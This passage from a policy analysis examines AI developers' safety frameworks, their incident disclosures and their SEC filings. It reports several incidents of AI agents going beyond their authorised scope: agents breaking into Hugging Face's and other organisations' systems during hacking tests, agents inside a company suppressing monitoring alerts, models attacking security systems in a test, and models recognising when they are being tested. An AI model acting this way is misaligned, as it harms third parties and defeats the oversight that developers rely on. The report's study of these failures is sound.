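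Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious, and they don't expect the same public reaction to a risk report that admits the danger and justifies release anyway. They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments within its own control, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on reporting risks but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. He meant that a company without a fixed stopping point can gradually get used to rising danger.

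Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep. This defence applies to the change that Anthropic explained at length, but not to the many smaller changes that Zhu found it hadn't mentioned.

Anthropic's conduct didn't change in February. It kept its existing protections, and it had never needed to carry out the pause. Anthropic says the old policy did lead it to build better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, because the policy made them a condition of releasing more capable models. It would probably have built some kind of filter without the policy, since other developers have, though perhaps later and with less effort. But some of those developers may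 have been following Anthropic's example, so their filters are weak evidence of what it would have done by itself.

Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused for long in a close race, with or without the pledge. This fits the break-even example, since it kept a manageable promise and withdrew one that might have made it lose its place among the leading developers. Yet nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed training for six weeks, so a delay of that length evidently doesn't require a written promise to pause.

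The rewrite did substitute promises to publish for a promise about conduct. Whether the public lost a safeguard depends on whether Anthropic would have honoured the old pledge. If it wouldn't have, the public lost a false assurance and gained documents that can expose problems, as the August risk report did with the unfiltered contractor traffic.

### What crossing a threshold changed at OpenAI

OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, well before its models came close to the highest level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level, called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards for a Critical model during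 development as well as before release.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply this rule to GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. OpenAI announced its first assessment in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), described what it had paused in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and gave its final decision in *Path to Astra* (2026). The table below refers to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

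| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the Hugging Face breach in July | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The breach |
| Later, for two weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | The breach, or the breach and Astra's test results |
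| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | It wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and limited its most advanced hacking features to a group of testers | Further tests and expert assessments |

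The breach clearly caused the first of these steps. OpenAI took it immediately, before it had drawn any conclusion about Astra, and Astra had no part in the attack. The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra's early results as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused after the breach to make its training systems more secure.

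The best evidence that the framework itself had an effect is that OpenAI treated two models differently. After the breach, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model could use tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had rated Sol High, one level below Critical. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The breach alone doesn't explain this difference, because OpenAI wrote both rules after it. But Astra was also the more capable model, and a worried company might have been stricter with it even without a defined Critical level.

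OpenAI also acted quickly and on incomplete evidence. It reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. It had already taken precautions over biology in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, so the breach can't be the only reason it took thresholds seriously. If OpenAI had not defined a level in advance, it could more easily have waited for conclusive results or described Astra as merely its best model so far.

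The steps were expensive enough to count as more than paperwork. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and it reported great cost and delays to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Because customers would notice such interruptions, outsiders can check a safeguard like this more easily than one that operates only inside the company.

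OpenAI still decided for itself when it had done enough, and it did so 25 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made five independent attempts would still get past Astra's refusals at least once about 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915⁵), and past Sol's about 93 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse, so neither figure is the chance of a successful attack. OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on how well all these layers work together, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

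In July, Johnston and Calvin argued that the model behind the Hugging Face breach already seemed to warrant a Critical rating. OpenAI has rated every model before Astra at High or below. If they are right, the framework should have required stricter controls before the breach, but it took effect only after the harm it was meant to prevent.

In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is consistent with OpenAI's 1 September explanation of its framework, in which it wrote that a Critical model needs protection against unauthorised actions by the model as well as against malicious users. But OpenAI's agents had recently attacked someone else's systems,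 so it had good reason to hold back such a model anyway, and the published account doesn't include a test score that would have required it to.

Without a framework, OpenAI would probably still have paused training after the breach and restricted Astra's hacking features in some way. It had already limited access to such features with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The framework more likely affected how early OpenAI announced that Astra might be exceptionally dangerous, and how strictly it controlled the model inside the company.

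### Agents that reached outside systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems while taking a test of hacking ability. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

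On 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches too. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic may have looked for such cases because of what happened at OpenAI, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

Developers had written much more about making models safe for customers than about containing them during tests. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to testing models without safety mechanisms such as the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it makes the test more dangerous. Version 3.0 includes recommendations for monitoring and restricting the models a company uses internally,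 but no rule for isolating a model under test.

Anthropic also removed cyber operations from version 3.0 of its policy without explaining why, as Williams and Freund point out. In 2025 the company had listed them as an ability that needed continuing investigation, and had hoped to publish an update about every six months. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the three breaches don't prove that wrong. But the policy can't have given readers much warning of a kind of accident that it no longer covered.

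In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested its safeguards against the events of July and concluded that the ones it had in place for customers at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the public was using OpenAI's models with better safeguards than its own testers had. A reader could have correctly understood a system card's description of those safeguards and still been wrong about how the company handled the same models internally.

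Three months before the breach, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) criticized how little developers disclosed about their internal use of models and found that the law had only partly dealt with the problem. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state a quarterly summary. The European code of practice calls for a description of how a company uses a model, including to develop other models. Neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer must report or make public.

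Some information was available. Anthropic had written that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development, and OpenAI that its researchers used a coding model to monitor and debug the training of new versions. Statements like these tell readers that a company uses its models for important work, but not who supervises them or what they can reach. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers answer more specific questions, including:

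- How do the models used internally differ from the public ones, especially in dangerous abilities such as hacking?
- Do they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- What safeguards apply to them, and has the developer tried to get a model past its own monitors?
- Which uses does the company prohibit, and what will it do if a model behaves worryingly?

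The question about safeguards comes closest to the gap at OpenAI. To answer it properly, someone would have had to list the activities the company monitored, and might have noticed that some tool-using runs were missing. But OpenAI could have truthfully replied that it monitored its highest-risk work. It would have found it harder to respond with a general assurance if asked what percentage of tool-using runs it monitored.

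The paper's definition of internal deployment may leave out the July accident. It covers models that carry out privileged tasks for the developer, such as AI research, producing training data or running evaluations. A model being evaluated isn't running the evaluation. The same model will often do privileged work too, and would then be covered, but a developer could describe that work fully without mentioning how it isolates its tests. Anthropic's risk reports have a similar limit, because they cover internal models that the company has deployed and considers significantly riskier than its public ones.

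Developers have good reasons for some secrecy about internal use. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed account of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. News that a company was devoting much more computing power to its internal models could also push competitors to move faster. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They cite David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Rein needed access to the system itself to find them, so a public description probably wouldn't have been enough.

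OpenAI made substantial changes after the breach. It required stronger isolation wherever models run code they have written, and arranged its networks so that compromising one system shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. In its new monitoring system, classifiers examine a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

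OpenAI also built a test based on the breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. It reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model can behave well in a test because it recognises the test or because its developer trained it against that particular failure. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, so having a monitoring system does not prove that it works.

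Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI promised to extend its framework to cover training as well as release, and to account for the environments its models operate in. This amounts to admitting that the old framework didn't adequately address the conditions in which the breach occurred.

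If neither company had published a framework, the breaches would probably have happened in much the same way. Both would still have wanted to know how well their models could hack, because customers pay for defensive uses of that ability and the companies have to guard against other uses. There is no sign that writing the documents took staff away from isolating the tests. The means-ends gap is a better explanation, because the developers were running the tests they had promised, and those tests caused the harm. The incidents led to more monitoring and isolation within weeks, whereas both companies still had serious gaps in how they contained their tests after years of publishing frameworks.

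### What three chosen cases cannot prove

These cases attracted attention because something dramatic happened. There might be no public record of a framework stopping a dangerous project early, or of a developer quietly adjusting a test to keep its model below a threshold. We therefore can't use three cases to estimate how often frameworks change what companies do. Both companies also publish far more than most developers, and there is no similar company without a framework to compare them with. With the mines, listed ones could be compared with unlisted ones.

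Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in how people explain their decisions. After a damaging breach, OpenAI would rather be seen as following a careful plan than as reacting to an emergency. Anthropic benefits if people believe its old pledge was unrealistic. Either account may be accurate, but neither company has published the internal discussions that would let outsiders check.

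The timing makes it especially hard to tell whether the framework or the Hugging Face breach led to OpenAI's response in the Astra case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and less than four weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. If the test results had arrived in June, before the breach, the response would have been much better evidence of what the framework could do by itself. Dated internal records might still separate the two causes, for example by showing whether staff had proposed the stricter rules for Astra before July. California's lawsuit could make some of those records public if the court orders OpenAI to hand them over.

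## What the same developers tell the public, regulators and investors

Even without a court order, developers send governments some confidential reports about their safety work. Developers that sell shares on the stock market must also tell investors what could go wrong, and investors can sue if that account misleads them. When a developer tells governments or investors something that its system cards omit, someone who has read only the cards knows less about the company than they think.

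The table compares the three channels with the most detailed rules: California and the European Union for regulators, and American federal law for investors.

| | Public | Regulators | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | System cards, safety frameworks, risk reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks, European model reports | A registration statement before the first sale of shares, then regular reports |
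| Content | Test results, safeguards and the case for release | Much the same with less removed, plus incidents | Whatever matters to the value of the shares |
| Who can read it | Anyone, after the company's redactions | Mostly officials | Anyone, once the filing is public |
| Timing | At a model's release, or on the company's own timetable | Within days of an incident, and about every three months in California | Before the sale, then every quarter, and within four business days of some events |
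| Penalty for a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation in California | The same in California, and up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the EU | Compensation for buyers, and possible action by the SEC or prosecutors |

### What officials receive and the public doesn't

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

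Two kinds of report go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. One is the summary of risks from internal use, due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The other is a report of any "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. Both are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

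The law's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that follow from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model, and harm from an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody will usually fall outside the definition, so officials may learn about such an attack from the newspapers.

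New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, including the rule that a developer who changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less than California allows, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

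Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to give officials more information than either state law requires. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office its full framework and, when it releases a model, a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include random samples of the model's answers in tests, which makes it harder for the developer to disclose only the reassuring ones. Signatories must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and these include serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured.

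The public gets much less under the code. Developers publish summaries of the framework and model report only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material. When a company changes its framework, it sends the changelog to the AI Office within five business days. An official could use the changelog to do what Zhu did with the published versions, but a journalist could use it only if the company also published it.

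A company will probably describe a failed safeguard more fully if attackers and competitors can't read the description. But in the two-audience model, making one statement to everybody disciplines the speaker, and confidential reports remove that discipline.

California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, regardless of the audience, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue. The EU can fine a developer for giving officials incorrect or misleading information, and the maximum fine rises with the company's revenue. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of 2025 revenue would be about $140 million. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, and 3 per cent of that would be about $1 billion.

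### Why companies warn investors about everything

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, the document that investors receive. Companies must disclose material facts. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts consider a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude.

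Under this test, an unlikely disaster can matter more than a likely but small loss. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $50 billion and a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $10 million. The expected cost of the accident is $500 million, and that of the lawsuit is $9 million. A lawyer who left out the accident because it probably won't happen would be making a serious mistake.

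Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the newly registered shares can claim compensation if the registration statement was materially false or left out something that made it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even if it was careful. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly. If the share price fell from $83 to $63 because of an undisclosed fact, the company could owe up to $2 billion for every 100 million shares. That is 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation, and buyers can sue without waiting for an official to act.

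A 1995 law shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that turn out wrong, as long as the statements come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Judges still tend to excuse a failed prediction in an offering if the prospectus specifically warned about what went wrong. A company's lawyers therefore have every reason to warn about anything they can think of, since leaving out a warning may cost the company billions.

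The SEC tries to limit this by discouraging generic risk disclosures and requiring a short summary when the risk factors run past 15 pages, but companies that go public routinely exceed that length.

A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse people's data when it allegedly already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. AI developers have had several accidents, so their lawyers can't safely write only that models "could" break into other people's systems.

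### What Anthropic wrote for investors

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October, priced its shares on 18 November and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for ordinary investors, so the prospectus also addressed some members of the public.

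The cover states that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate. SEC staff can ask a company to explain or expand its disclosures, but they don't test the company's AI models to check its claims about them.

The risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks. The length therefore suggests cautious lawyers as much as a dangerous product. Many of the pages cover matters that have little to do with safety, such as keeping staff, opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers.

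The safety passages in Anthropic's S-1 are still unusual for a company trying to sell shares. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that some of its own people share this concern, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also writes that its models do a growing part of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine this work.

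On three subjects, we can set the filing beside what Anthropic told the public at around the same time.

| Subject | For the public | In the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that notice they are being tested | The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports about 30 per cent more comments about being tested than from Claude Opus 4.6 | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
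| Adequacy of safeguards | The August risk report describes the gap in the weapons filters on contractor traffic | Monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external use, and may miss subtle misbehaviour |
| Slowing down | On listing day, chief executive Dario Amodei promises to take "as long as is necessary" | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators by itself, but wants the whole industry to slow down together |

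The first row matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of the Mythos findings, Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, and saw less sign of a large change in how the model reasons about tests. Six months earlier, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment, Anthropic said this didn't undermine its judgement that the model was safe. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic nevertheless called the finding an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic.

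In both cases the public got a number and some reassurance. Investors got a broader and more worrying statement, but the quoted passage contains no number. Someone who read only the S-1 would learn that Anthropic may become worse at judging its models, but could not tell how serious the problem is. The system card gives a measurement, but readers who saw nothing else might not realise that the company expected its measurements to become less reliable.

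The S-1 differs less from the risk report. Anthropic had already written there in August, two months before the S-1 became public, that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A careful reader of the risk report would have found little surprising in the S-1's passage on measuring alignment.

The public August report was more informative about safeguards than the S-1. It identified which filters were off, on what traffic and for how long. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the S-1 admits monitoring is incomplete. That admission is broader, because it isn't limited to contractors or biological weapons, but it doesn't specify how much activity Anthropic leaves unmonitored.

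The S-1 is more specific about accidents that had already happened. It describes security tests in which four models gained unauthorised access to real systems because an outside partner had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. We would expect this kind of detail from lawyers who know the danger of presenting a past event as a future risk. But Anthropic had already disclosed breaches publicly in July, so the filing didn't reveal the problem itself.

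Anthropic's statements differ more on slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the S-1 that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also found a claim in the filing that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't use its models to build better ones. Amodei sounded much firmer on listing day, when he promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

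Eleven days later, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for the rest of the industry. Its conduct was closer to what Amodei had told the public than to what Mowshowitz found in the S-1. This is only one decision, and six weeks may not be enough to lose a lead, but it suggests that the document with the highest penalties is not always the best guide to what a company will do.

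For now, Anthropic is the only one of the two big specialist developers we can check this way. OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but no public version is known. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while people are so worried about AI safety. Investors and the public may therefore have to wait until at least 2027 to read what OpenAI's lawyers think it should warn them about.

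### The missing figure for safety spending

In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. Fortune later reported, citing people who knew the team, that the team never received anything close to that amount. The promise had brought OpenAI much favourable attention, and OpenAI did not have to account for the result in any official document.

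Reuters found no figure for safety spending in Anthropic's draft prospectus, and neither CBS News nor Boston 25 News mentions one in its account of the public version. A prospectus contains audited accounts, but accounting rules require only a total for research and development, not a separate figure for safety. A company may omit that figure unless the omission makes something else it has written misleading.

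A share of research computing is also easy to misread. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on computing, uses 40 per cent of it for research and gives a tenth of that research share to safety. It can truthfully announce that safety gets 10 per cent of its research computing, although that is $400 million, or 4 per cent of the total. The figure also depends on what the developer counts as safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do something harmful and easier to sell, so it could be counted as safety work or product development.

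Some facts in the S-1 help put public claims in proportion. According to Mowshowitz's reading of it, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the 100 or more people it moved to safety projects in November were roughly 2 per cent of its staff. That is a real commitment, but we can't tell whether it was a large increase without knowing how many people already worked on safety.

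Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, the company may spend more on safety than an investor would guess. This would resemble the brownwashing that Kim and Lyon found among utilities, which understated their environmental work when they had to worry about shareholders. A published figure for safety spending would settle the question better than the prospectus or Amodei's speeches, because auditors and lawyers would have to agree on what it meant.

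### Whether liability made the filing franker

The State of AI, a small news site, argues that warnings about extinction used to do Anthropic no harm and even helped it stand out as the careful developer. In a prospectus, the same warning becomes a legal statement to potential investors. On this view, the S-1 deserves more trust than an essay or a system card because somebody will have to pay if it is wrong.

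The argument is right about omissions, because a company that knew of a serious breach and left it out would be taking an enormous risk. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers looked hard for such breaches, but much weaker evidence of how likely management thinks the dangers are. Under Section 11, a company can be liable for warning too little but almost never for warning too much. Managers will therefore include a disaster they think has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and will probably include one they think has a 0.1 per cent chance in much the same words.

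A company writing a system card has the opposite incentive, because it is explaining why releasing the model was reasonable. Anthropic could hold the same beliefs while writing both the system card and the S-1. In the S-1, the facts that should change a reader's mind are those a general warning wouldn't need, such as the 34-hour session or the gaps in monitoring.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The passages that Boston 25 News quotes support part of this. Anthropic warns that if models develop faster than safeguards, the result could be safety incidents or reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". It also lists an accident at another developer as a risk because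 it might lead to a public backlash and stricter rules.

This is partly because SEC rules require a company to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares, so even a sincere writer has to describe a pandemic in terms of lost revenue. That leaves out most of the harm, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. For example, if an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and would do $10 trillion of damage and wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion for the world, but only $1.5 billion of that affects what the shares are worth.

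Anthropic comes close to admitting this when it warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For investors, that means the company could face claims it can't pay, but it also means that nobody would fully compensate the victims. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a matter of governance with consequences for society.

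I think both readings are partly right, but about different things. Liability probably led Anthropic to disclose past accidents and known weaknesses more fully. It gave the company no reason to discuss harm to outsiders as a concern in its own right, and the format discouraged doing so. The public risk reports cover that harm better, although nobody can claim compensation if the reports are wrong.

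It is also hard to separate the influence of the S-1 from that of the risk reports. Anthropic submitted its first draft S-1 in June and published its August risk report while the SEC could still have been reviewing the draft. Lawyers would have wanted the two documents to agree, so fear of liability may have made the risk report franker too.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publicly file every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The SEC also normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after an offering. Someone could then compare the June draft with the October version, as Zhu compared safety frameworks, and check which warnings Anthropic added after the July disclosures and which ones SEC staff had asked for. If the staff's questions led Anthropic to disclose important facts about safeguards,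 that would be strong evidence that SEC review produces information that voluntary publication doesn't.

Investors weren't put off. Orders were nearly seven times the number of shares on sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and the shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price. The mine-safety notices lowered share prices because each reported something new about a particular mine. But Anthropic had discussed its worst fears in public for years, so most buyers had presumably taken them into account or decided that the possible profits were worth the risk.

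Shareholders who do object will have limited power. According to the S-1, the founders together have 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Investors can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders to demand more safety work or to stop it.

### What other companies tell their investors

Anthropic's filing is far more open about AI risk than the typical large company's reports. Saeri and colleagues read an annual report from each of 200 listed companies, along with other documents on AI. They looked for 24 kinds of risk and counted a risk as acknowledged if the company recognised it, whether or not it described a response. Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage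 points.

The gaps are widest for the risks that experts worry about most. In a companion survey, 272 experts rated dangerous capabilities, racing between developers and the concentration of power among the most severe risks. Almost no company acknowledged any of these. Companies whose role made them most responsible for a risk did not acknowledge it more often than others did. This fits the earlier finding that AI developers mentioned misalignment far less than discrimination.

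That difference doesn't necessarily mean developers are hiding something. Discrimination is already illegal in many settings, and companies have decades of practice at warning investors about it. Lawyers were much less familiar with misalignment in January and February 2026, when the researchers collected most of the documents. Still, a developer that omits misalignment from everything it publishes leaves its investors less informed than Anthropic's.

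Saeri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Uberti-Bona Marin and others of companies' annual reports to the SEC (10-Ks). It examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, such as breaking a new AI law or falling behind a rival. Many warnings were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

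Compulsory reporting quickly brought AI into company filings, but much of the resulting text was boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues found a similar weakness in 8-Ks, the notices that companies file when something important happens. They collected 7,856 notices from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI, and almost all concerned business deals or financial results. Some companies may have had no serious AI accident to report, but 8-Ks also have no category for AI incidents, so a company that has had one must decide for itself whether it is material and which category to file it under.

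Strauss and colleagues propose a category modelled on the SEC's 2023 cyberattack rule, which gives a company four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material. They say the rule made reports faster and easier to compare, and that companies appear to be devoting more resources to cybersecurity. A similar rule for AI, if it worked as well, would close part of the gap left by California's narrow definition, since a break-in that injured nobody could still matter to investors. But the test would again be harm to the company rather than to the public.

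American authorities have brought cases over AI-washing, the practice of making false claims about AI to investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he had told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when in fact workers overseas did it by hand.

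These cases are about companies that claimed to have more AI than they did. A case about safety claims would be much harder to prove. Investigators can count how many purchases a computer completed, but they would struggle to show that a developer didn't honestly believe its model was below a capability threshold. Private lawsuits are a little more common. Strauss and colleagues count seven securities class actions over AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the part of 2025 they covered. They describe this rise as nearly exponential, but three small counts are weak evidence for that.

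Now that Anthropic is listed, its system cards carry more legal risk too. Federal law forbids materially false statements that deceive investors, whatever document they appear in. Outside a registration statement, though, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague promises, such as a statement that safety is a priority. A sentence like "our classifiers run on all external traffic" is riskier because someone could prove it false. A cautious lawyer might let the engineers keep that sentence only after it has been checked, which would improve the company's safety work, but a busier one might delete it.

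## Outside checking: what audits and certification add

A company's lawyers check its claims to protect the company, while an outside auditor can check them on behalf of everyone else. This outside checking, known as assurance, raises the chance of exposure in the break-even example. It has long been used in pollution control, where it has worked badly when the polluter hired the auditor and nobody rechecked the auditor's work.

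### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that the main American trade association adopted at the end of the 1980s. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. At first no outsider had to verify that members kept this promise, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

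King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly.

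Since dirtier companies tended to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members can't show the effect of membership. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using the characteristics of other companies in the industry to predict who would join. They estimate that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so many members were probably still getting cleaner, but by less than if they hadn't joined.

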